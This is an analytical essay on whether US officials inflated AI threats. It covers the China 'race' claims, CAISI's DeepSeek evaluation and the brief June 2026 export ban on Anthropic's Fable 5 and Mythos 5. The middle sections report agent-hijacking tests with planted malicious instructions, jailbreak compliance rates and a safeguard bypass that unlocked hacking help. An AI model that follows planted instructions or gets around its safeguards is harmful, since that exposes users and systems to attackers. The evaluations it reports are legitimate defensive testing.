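The fear that China will overtake the United States in AI dates from July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed at once, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Like the fears of bomber and missile gaps, this one is about which of two countries is ahead. Company executives have often warned that America is falling behind. Two official commissions gave the idea authority, though neither said that the United States had fallen behind overall.

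### The National Security Commission on AI, 2021

Congress formed the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior people from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's cloud business. The central warning of its final report, published in March 2021, was that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to pass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change" (quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*).

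The commission's warning that China could take the lead in AI is hard to fault, because China had published that ambition and the commissioners stated a condition and a time limit. The headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) made the stronger claim that China would dominate.

The commission's leaders, Schmidt and Work, were also blunter in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. Most of their evidence concerns the government's slow adoption of AI, its shortage of skilled staff, and the country's dependence on chips from Taiwan. These were real weaknesses, but they don't show that American companies were unprepared to compete.

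Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. They expected federal spending to eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of that money would go to companies like those that employed several commissioners. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners from Microsoft and Google abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

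### A Manhattan Project for AI, 2024

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, went further in November 2024. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that at least equals humans in every kind of thinking. It also recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence priority rating for their supplies.

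Most of the evidence in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is reassuring. The commission found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and industry insiders had told The New York Times that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, had said two years. However, some analysts thought that by June 2024 two Chinese models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures.

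The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's full 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation. Yet Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. He thought the 2017 Chinese plan described ordinary industrial growth, since its main target was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030. He compared the commission's case to the missile gap.

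Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and defined AGI sometimes as matching human abilities and sometimes as surpassing the best human minds. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, but they are irrelevant to what China was doing. A plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later. Lovely accepted that China might be racing, but he argued, rightly, that a commission proposing a race should have shown that there was one. Helberg's claim fails the evidence test, judging by everything the commission published.

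Later Chinese documents don't support the claim that China's government is racing to build AGI either. Transformer notes that the government's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Nor has the government pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led project would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

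The commission could have defended its programme without claiming that China was racing. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, came closer to doing so in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), where he said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. His argument rests on the importance of being first, so it would hold even if China had barely started.

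By March 2026 the commission's staff were worried about manufacturing instead. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argued that freely available models let Chinese manufacturers use AI with less computing power, and that the factories then produce valuable data. Even successful limits on China's access to chips might not prevent this advantage. This concern fits China's stated policy much better than a race to AGI does, but it also means the United States could stay ahead on the 2024 measure and still be losing on the 2026 one.

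### The government tests DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download and run. The surprise cut the value of American technology stocks by $1 trillion, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Some people called it a "Sputnik moment". Tim Fist, testifying to the House science committee that year, thought the comparison was misleading, because DeepSeek's best work matched American models from about eight months earlier and relied heavily on American technology.

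President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of test questions and tasks, known as benchmarks. It published the results in September 2025, and they appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

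- **Ability.** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20 percent more tasks.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.
- **Hijacking.** CAISI planted malicious instructions in the way of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow them as leading American models.
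- **Jailbreaking.** With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration was now claiming a comfortable lead, and the danger it warned of had shifted from losing the race to using foreign AI.

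Some of the ratios sound worse than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one DeepSeek model gave misleading government narratives in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. CAISI's announcement gave only the ratio for hijacking. The jailbreaking result is alarming however it is interpreted.

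Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models without safeguards, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He argued that DeepSeek's own app sends data to China but a downloaded copy of the model sends nothing, and that officials had not clearly distinguished the two. He also objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks nobody could check and had not compared DeepSeek with other open models.

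The first objection is partly fair, since CAISI cited rising downloads alongside its warnings about national security. But the announcement did not allege spyware, and attackers can still hijack a downloaded model. The last objection is mostly wrong, because one of the four American models was gpt-oss, which OpenAI lets anyone download, though CAISI left out other well-known open models. Private benchmarks involve a trade-off, because outsiders can't check them but developers can't train their models on the answers.

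CAISI's later work is the best evidence that its staff were not simply producing what Lutnick wanted. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, using benchmarks it had committed to in advance (CAISI 2026). It found the model cheaper than the comparable American one on five of seven tests, which reversed its earlier message on cost. It still put DeepSeek about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two.

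### Who promoted the race, and what they received

Transformer has collected many of the claims and benefits, and the table sets some of them side by side.

| Who | What they said about China | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Its chief executive said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Scale AI | Its chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI | A $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022 |
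| Defense Department | In 2019 the secretary warned of China's ambitions and asked technology companies to help | Its AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | In 2024 he wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake | His hedge fund, which invests in chips, energy and data centres, manages over $1.5 billion |

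These benefits are documented, but nobody has shown that the warnings produced them. The Pentagon might have bought the same software even if China had no AI industry, and someone who sincerely expects a huge build-out of data centres would naturally invest in it.

An episode from 2017, which Transformer cites from The New Yorker, is better evidence of motive. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's opinion, but the official had tried to assess the claim.

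Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes them, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, citing it as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright rules on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Each company's proposal suited its own business, much as each armed service's missile estimate had suited its budget. Some of the proposals may still be right, and someone who feared a Chinese lead would also recommend Anthropic's.

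The race has also been used to justify a decision after it was made. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1, so the release is very unlikely to have been the reason. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

Think tanks are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. But Transformer, one of the sharpest critics of the controls, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder too. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank associated with Schmidt, says that the United States leads in AI, though it thinks China is well ahead in batteries and 5G networks.

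### How large is the lead?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. No comparable index existed in 2021, so the first commission's description of China as a "peer" can't be checked against one.

Other estimates for 2026 look quite different. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, measures the gap as a percentage of performance, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives its figure for June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure, along with estimates from Stanford University's AI Index and from Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has reasons to prefer a low estimate.

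| Date | Estimated US lead | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | At least one year | Engineers and insiders, quoted by USCC |
| April 2024 | At least two years | Joe Tsai, quoted by USCC |
| 2025 | About eight months | Fist |
| March 2026 | 2.7 percent | Stanford |
| April 2026 | About eight months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | 6 percent | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| September 2026 | About 3 percent | Bloomberg Intelligence |
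| October 2026 | Two to three months | Zhang Yaqin |

A lead of 3 percent and a lead of eight months can describe nearly the same gap between two models. CAISI scores each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two scores. A 200-point advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by about three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and China's DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which implies that GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are more than 12 times DeepSeek's.

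If DeepSeek has a 50 percent chance of completing a hard task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time, a gap of 43 points. On an easy task that DeepSeek gets right 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99.6 percent of the time, a gap of less than five points. CAISI's results follow this pattern. The two models tied at 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent to DeepSeek's 44 on a private software test and 71 to 32 on cybersecurity. Averaging mostly easy benchmarks therefore makes it look as though China has almost caught up.

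*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous scaling01, explains that converting scores into months also takes some judgment. If a Chinese model scores between an American model from ten months ago and a better one from six months ago, the lag could be counted as ten months, six months, or a figure in between estimated from a trend line.

Chinese models have probably gained ground this year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which DW described as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. British and American institutes tested its hacking skills and placed it well below the leading American models, though above the best open model of the month before (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). That result rests on only a few tests. The gap with American models may now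 be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could reach nine months as the United States tightens its chip controls and cracks down on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

### The case for alarm

People who played down Chinese AI have made mistakes too. Tsai's estimate of two years was well above the longest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Investors would not have sold a trillion dollars of shares over R1 if they had expected it. Five months before that sell-off, *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, had called the idea of China as a mere copier "false and outdated". ITIF went too far in saying that Chinese models exceeded their global peers, but it was closer to the truth than the people R1 surprised. Gul adds that China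 has dozens of capable AI companies, so an American lead over any one of them is not very secure.

A narrow lead could also matter a great deal. Many officials under Biden came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up enormously, a country eight months behind might never catch up, whereas with steady progress the lead would only mean eight months of better products. The case for treating a small lead as a matter of national survival therefore depends on a sudden acceleration, and the benchmark scores can't show whether one is coming.

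Even a modest chance of such an acceleration might justify heavy spending, but it is not evidence that China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Chinese officials who read in the AI Action Plan that America is in a race for "global dominance" have more reason to start racing.

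### Why nobody can score this case yet

Historians could eventually check the bomber gap against a number, but no single number shows which country leads in AI. The United States has the most capable models, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in the month before China Daily's article. People who care about military research and people who care about which country supplies the world's software can name different leaders from the same figures.

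The comparisons also cover only released models. An American or Chinese laboratory could have a much better one that no outside tester has seen. Whether Chinese leaders are secretly pursuing AGI is a question about their intentions. Soviet intentions took decades to clarify and in some respects never became clear.

The 2021 forecast at least has a deadline, 2031. But the commissioners predicted what would happen if trends did not change, and the government then changed them. The commissioners had recommended tighter export controls, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the policy, had worked at the commission. If the United States is still ahead in 2031, the benchmarks will be consistent both with supporters' claims that the controls worked and with critics' claims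 that China was never going to win.

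## How the US government treated AI dangers in 2026

In 2026, US officials mostly talked about AI in public as a race with China, but their one emergency measure targeted an American company. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The department lifted the ban eighteen days later.

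### The June suspension

Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreigners both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for all customers. Its less powerful models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and tells AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

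The concern was hacking. Anthropic had built safeguards into Fable 5 to stop people from using it to attack computer systems, and researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier of cloud computing, had found a way around them. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports Anthropic's later account that the bypass let the researchers find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Officials were already uneasy because Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was so good at finding such flaws that it could threaten critical computer networks if misused.

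In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the ban, Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed had led to the ban, and it called the finding minor. It said that the flaws in the demonstration were few, simple and already known, and that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do as much.

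Anthropic distinguished narrow bypasses, which unlock some help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which would unlock a wide range of what the safeguards block. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal bypass. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, and doubted that any company could yet prevent every narrow one. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, the leading companies could hardly release anything new.

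The government gave the public much less information. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official said the controls were imposed because Anthropic's response to the government's concerns had damaged trust in the company. A ban may be a fair response to a company that ignores warnings, but if that was the reason, the severity of the ban doesn't show how dangerous officials thought the bypass was.

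Neither account comes from a disinterested source. Anthropic was losing business every day, and it first described only a few known flaws, a milder account than the one it gave later. Amazon had little to gain from embarrassing a major customer, which makes its report more credible. The evidence test is hard to apply because officials published no estimate of the danger to compare with the evidence. Judging by the public information, most of which comes from Anthropic, a recall looks like a heavy response to a narrow bypass.

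Whether the ban was worth its cost depends on how much safer it made anyone. The earlier rule for precautions assumed that the precaution would reliably prevent the loss. If it only lowers the chance of an attack from p to q, then it is worth taking when

(p − q) × L > C

If a serious attack would cost $20 billion, and eighteen days without the models cost Anthropic and its customers $200 million, the ban had to lower the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. But if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, the ban barely changed that chance and achieved little, however terrible an attack would have been. Anthropic's claim about rival models was therefore its best argument, and independent testers could have checked it.

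The ban also fit the danger poorly. Its terms would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while locking out Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom presumably worked on the safeguards. The Commerce Department probably used export controls because they were the power it had available.

The department lifted the controls after reviewing the security concerns and working with Anthropic, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic announced the decision on the evening of 30 June, according to *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026). The public can see the terms mainly from who regained access to each model. Fable 5 returned for everyone, but Mythos 5, the more powerful model, returned only for a group of US organisations that the government had approved.

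On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. The request makes it less likely that the ban was only a punishment for Anthropic. By the end of June the government was deciding who could use OpenAI's newest model and Anthropic's most powerful one.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

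Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any plan to license AI models. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and it is usually known as Executive Order 14409. Trump began by praising the AI industry and refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He then gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for reviewing new models:

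1. The agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are still working on qualifies.
4. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

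Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases.

The ban on Anthropic's models did not legally contradict this promise, because Trump had also left the agencies' existing powers, including export controls, untouched. But it changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. A company could still decline the review, but it now knew that officials might ban a model that worried them.

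Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare. In mid-October the government had not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

This secrecy could hide mistakes in either direction. If the NSA sets its threshold too low, it gets an early look at more models that are good at finding software flaws, and such models are valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. If it sets the threshold too high, dangerous models reach the public without a review. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules about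 which companies the framework applies to and what those companies are asked to do.

The order is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and those attacks are on computers. Trump did not mention AI systems that escape human control or help people make biological weapons. Benjamin Friedman's account of agencies predicts roughly this choice, because the United States has large organisations of computer security specialists and nothing of comparable size for runaway AI.

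Trump was even more encouraging to the AI industry in the autumn. In a 19 September post quoted in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), he promised not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry and said that existing criminal and civil law could deal with anything bad. Ten days later the White House (2026) published an executive order entitled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", an unlikely choice of title for officials who wanted the public to fear superintelligence.

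Lind agrees that existing law is adequate with some changes, and counts Lina Khan, a combative regulator of big companies under President Biden, as an ally. Khan wrote that AI has no exemption from the law, but also that new efforts must accompany enforcement. Lind's main argument is that there is no single "AI" to regulate, only a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and security. This argument works well for harms that a court can remedy afterwards, but badly for irreversible ones. The June dispute was also about a single model that people could use for almost anything.

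### One page in thirty-four

Each year the US intelligence agencies publish a joint assessment of threats to the country, mainly over the next twelve months. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) devotes about one of its 34 pages to AI, roughly as much as to the Arctic. It does not list AI among the agencies' top concerns for the homeland, which are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, rivalry between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

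Much of the page is about AI's uses and the competition with China. The agencies write that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars, and that it could help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They also call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and say engineers must reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys these applications widely. They do not discuss how likely a loss of control is or what it would look like.

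They are far more specific about other subjects:

| Subject | What the agencies say |
|---|---|
| Missiles that threaten the United States | More than 3,000 now, and more than 16,000 by 2035 |
| Synthetic opioids | More than 38,000 American deaths in a year |
| Al-Qaeda | 15,000 to 28,000 members |
| North Korean cybercrime | At least $1 billion a year |
| Quantum computers | A powerful enough one, which nobody has built, could break current encryption |
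| AI | Humans must keep control of it |

The sentence about keeping control of AI is advice rather than an estimate, so later evidence could not show that it was too high or too low, as it could for the missile forecast.

Most surprisingly, the agencies' pages on cyberattacks describe hackers from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs without mentioning AI, although a few pages earlier the agencies had written that AI could affect cyber operations. The pages on biological weapons don't mention AI either. The agencies used information up to 14 March. Three months later, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models because they might help hackers.

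Journalists have described the same page in opposite ways. Defense One reported that the agencies had elevated AI to a top global threat but had left out disinformation. Klippenstein wrote in September that the agencies "echo none of the hysterics" in the news. He quotes three sentences from the assessment and says they are all the agencies say about AI's dangers. The assessment also has lines about weapons design, cyber operations and China, but it doesn't mention human extinction or superintelligence.

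This may reflect the assessment's usual scope rather than, as Klippenstein believes, a sensible judgment that AI merely magnifies existing threats. The assessment looks mainly one year ahead and deals mostly with foreign governments, terrorists and criminals, so it would not usually cover a danger that an American company might create by accident in five years' time. Klippenstein also cites a Department of Homeland Security assessment in which AI adds "layers of complexity" to familiar problems such as propaganda, fraud and extremism, but that document dates from 2024.

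RAND researchers studied whether AI could cause human extinction through engineered pathogens, nuclear war or geoengineering. In Klippenstein's summary, they found major physical and practical obstacles to AI doing so by any of these routes. This supports Klippenstein's case better than an agency's silence does, because someone who disagrees can examine the obstacles.

Other critics think the agencies are too relaxed about threats in general. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), which the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies carries on its website, argues that the assessment understates cyber risks and China's plans for Taiwan. The agencies had already warned readers in the foreword not to assume that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States, and not to underrate the problems that do.

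### Who profits from alarm

AI companies were much more vocal. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 signatories, including both companies, warned that hospitals, technology firms and other businesses could soon face AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Critics make two versions of the charge that AI companies sell fear. One is about publicity, which Klippenstein thinks technologists profit from. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful.

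The other version is about regulation. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. The same week Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, said that large technology companies were manufacturing fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

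Klippenstein thinks LeCun and Ng may be right about these motives, but points out that they have interests of their own. Both champion open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs. If the government required licences that only large companies could afford, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably benefit and businesses built on open-weight models would suffer. Klippenstein tells readers that everyone in the AI debate is trying to sell them something. That includes Klippenstein, whose article opens with an appeal for paid subscriptions.

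The events of June partly test the charge. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos helped to alarm officials, who then forced its newest products off the market for eighteen days, an expensive result if the warnings were meant as advertising. Anthropic might still gain in the long run from a reputation for powerful models, so these events do not refute the publicity version of the charge, but they do show that a company cannot control what a government does with its warnings.

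The regulatory version looks somewhat weaker. A company that wants rules to keep out competitors should welcome a long government review, yet industry representatives opposed one. They may not have been speaking for Anthropic, though. While protesting the ban, Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. A company could say this because it was sincerely worried or because it hoped for rules that smaller rivals could not meet.

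Executive Order 14409 points to a third way of profiting, in which a company can win customers through fear of its own product. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The models that could help hackers are therefore also products for defending against them. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, similarly combined a warning about AI with advice to use it (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). The advice may well be sound, because defenders without AI could fall behind attackers who have it.

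### An emergency without legal force

On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency". The statement changed no law, because only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed the speech. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had written a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but it had been stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and he is due to become a committee chairman again.

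Sanders had something to gain from the speech. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) describes him as building a political playbook around human survival. Many voters share this worry. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

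Even so, Sanders was fairly careful. He spoke of the "possible loss" of many millions of jobs, conceded that the fears of leading experts might prove misplaced, and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". A ban on the most advanced AI could be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, but it would also have drawbacks. Sanders gave no estimate of the risk, so his listeners could not weigh it against them.

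### Overstatement or understatement

Sanders and the AI companies are not security institutions, but the institutions themselves did several things in 2026 that fit the theory of threat inflation. The Commerce Department forced two products off the market on evidence it did not publish, and a senior official then justified this by citing the company's behaviour. When the alarm ended, the government kept some of the control it had gained, through its list of approved users for Mythos 5 and a framework that outsiders could not read.

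Other facts do not fit the theory well. Officials lifted the ban after eighteen days, which they would have had no reason to do if they wanted to keep the public afraid, and they did not use it to campaign for money. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the White House budget office to find out whether existing grants had money to spare for AI security, whereas General LeMay asked for another $3.8 billion. This contrast is weak evidence, since a president cannot appropriate new money by executive order.

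The argument that the government understated AI dangers rests mostly on what officials left out. The intelligence agencies wrote about cyberattacks without mentioning AI, and Trump's review system tests only for hacking ability. Trump and the agencies also had reasons to be reassuring. Trump had promised to help the industry grow. The agencies, which work for him, put his priorities of drugs and migration near the front of their assessment and credited him in the foreword with sealing the Mexican border. Political pressure can lead agencies to understate threats as well as exaggerate them, though this does not prove that they played down AI to please him.

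The contrast between March and June may mean that the agencies missed a danger in March, that the Commerce Department overreacted in June, or that the evidence changed in between. The evidence did change in part, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only days before the ban, and an annual report cannot keep up with products that change every few months. But the agencies already knew in March that AI could affect cyber operations, so the new models do not fully excuse them. And if Anthropic described the bypass accurately, the department overreacted too.

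These explanations are compatible, because a government can say too little about a danger in general and still overreact to one instance of it. The public record of 2026 looks more like this than like a campaign of alarm. But if the classified tests showed that Fable 5 gave hackers far more help than Anthropic admitted, the ban was reasonable and the silence in March looks worse. If they showed what Anthropic said they would, the Commerce Department inconvenienced a great many people for little benefit.

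## What the cases share and where they differ

The June ban on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. The missile gap claim lasted almost four years, and the national terrorism alert level never fell below yellow. The table compares all seven cases. The time to correct is the period from the first prominent claim until the government accepted a lower figure or dropped the measure.

| Case | Who made the claim | Who stood to gain | Dissent inside government | What could settle it | Time to correct | What outlasted it |
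|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap | Air Force, then all agencies | Air Force, Senate Democrats | From 1957 | Photographs, factory counts | About 3 years | $900 million in extra funds |
| Missile gap | All agencies, later mainly the Air Force | Air Force, missile makers, Kennedy | Army and Navy, from 1960 | Satellite photographs | About 4 years | 1,000 Minutemen, 41 Polaris submarines |
| Soviet superiority | Team B, Air Force | Opponents of détente | State Department | Tests for missile accuracy; nothing for intentions | About 7 years for accuracy | Forecasts that stayed too high until at least 1988 |
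| Iraq | President, senior officials, most agencies | Advocates of the war, Iraqi exiles | State and Energy Departments | Inspections | About 18 months | The war |
| Terrorism alerts | White House, DHS | Perhaps the president | DHS, in 2004 | Arrests for single plots; nothing for the general level | A month or less for national orange alerts; never for yellow | Public bulletins, until 2025 |
| AI race with China | Two commissions, companies, officials | Contractors, AI companies, investors | CAISI measured a US lead | Benchmarks for released models; nothing yet for China's aims | Not settled | Too early to say |
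| June 2026 ban | Commerce Department | Officials, who gained a say over users | None made public | Independent tests of the bypass | 18 days | Approved users for Mythos 5 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The June ban, for example, may have been a response to a real danger. Garthoff thinks nearly all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, but the National Institute for Public Policy still holds that the official estimates had become "divorced from reality" and that Team B changed how the CIA judged the Soviet threat.

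### Who raises the alarm

By a rough count, agencies started three of the alarms, leaders two and outsiders two. Even the outsiders had help from inside the government. The Air Force first wrote in a February 1960 dissent that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, and Garthoff notes that this dissent reappeared in most estimates on the subject for thirty years.

Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, blames administrations for threat inflation. Cavanaugh examines early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation in Vietnam and the Iraq war, and finds that what officials told the public differed markedly from what they knew in private. But in all three cases an administration had to sell a foreign policy to Congress and the voters, so leaders were bound to be prominent. In the bomber and missile gaps, the president was the chief sceptic, and some of those who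 gained from the alarm were his opponents. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, hyping Sputnik suited the Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960.

Benjamin Friedman's chapter for the Cato Institute draws on a better account of who takes an alarm to the public, by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight with a crowd watching. The crowd can decide the result, so a fighter who is losing has reason to draw it in. This account fits the generals and senators who could not persuade Eisenhower to buy as many bombers as they wanted. It also fits Bush, who had the support of most of the agencies but still needed Congress and the public to back a war. It doesn't fit June 2026, when the Commerce Department could act alone and told the public very little.

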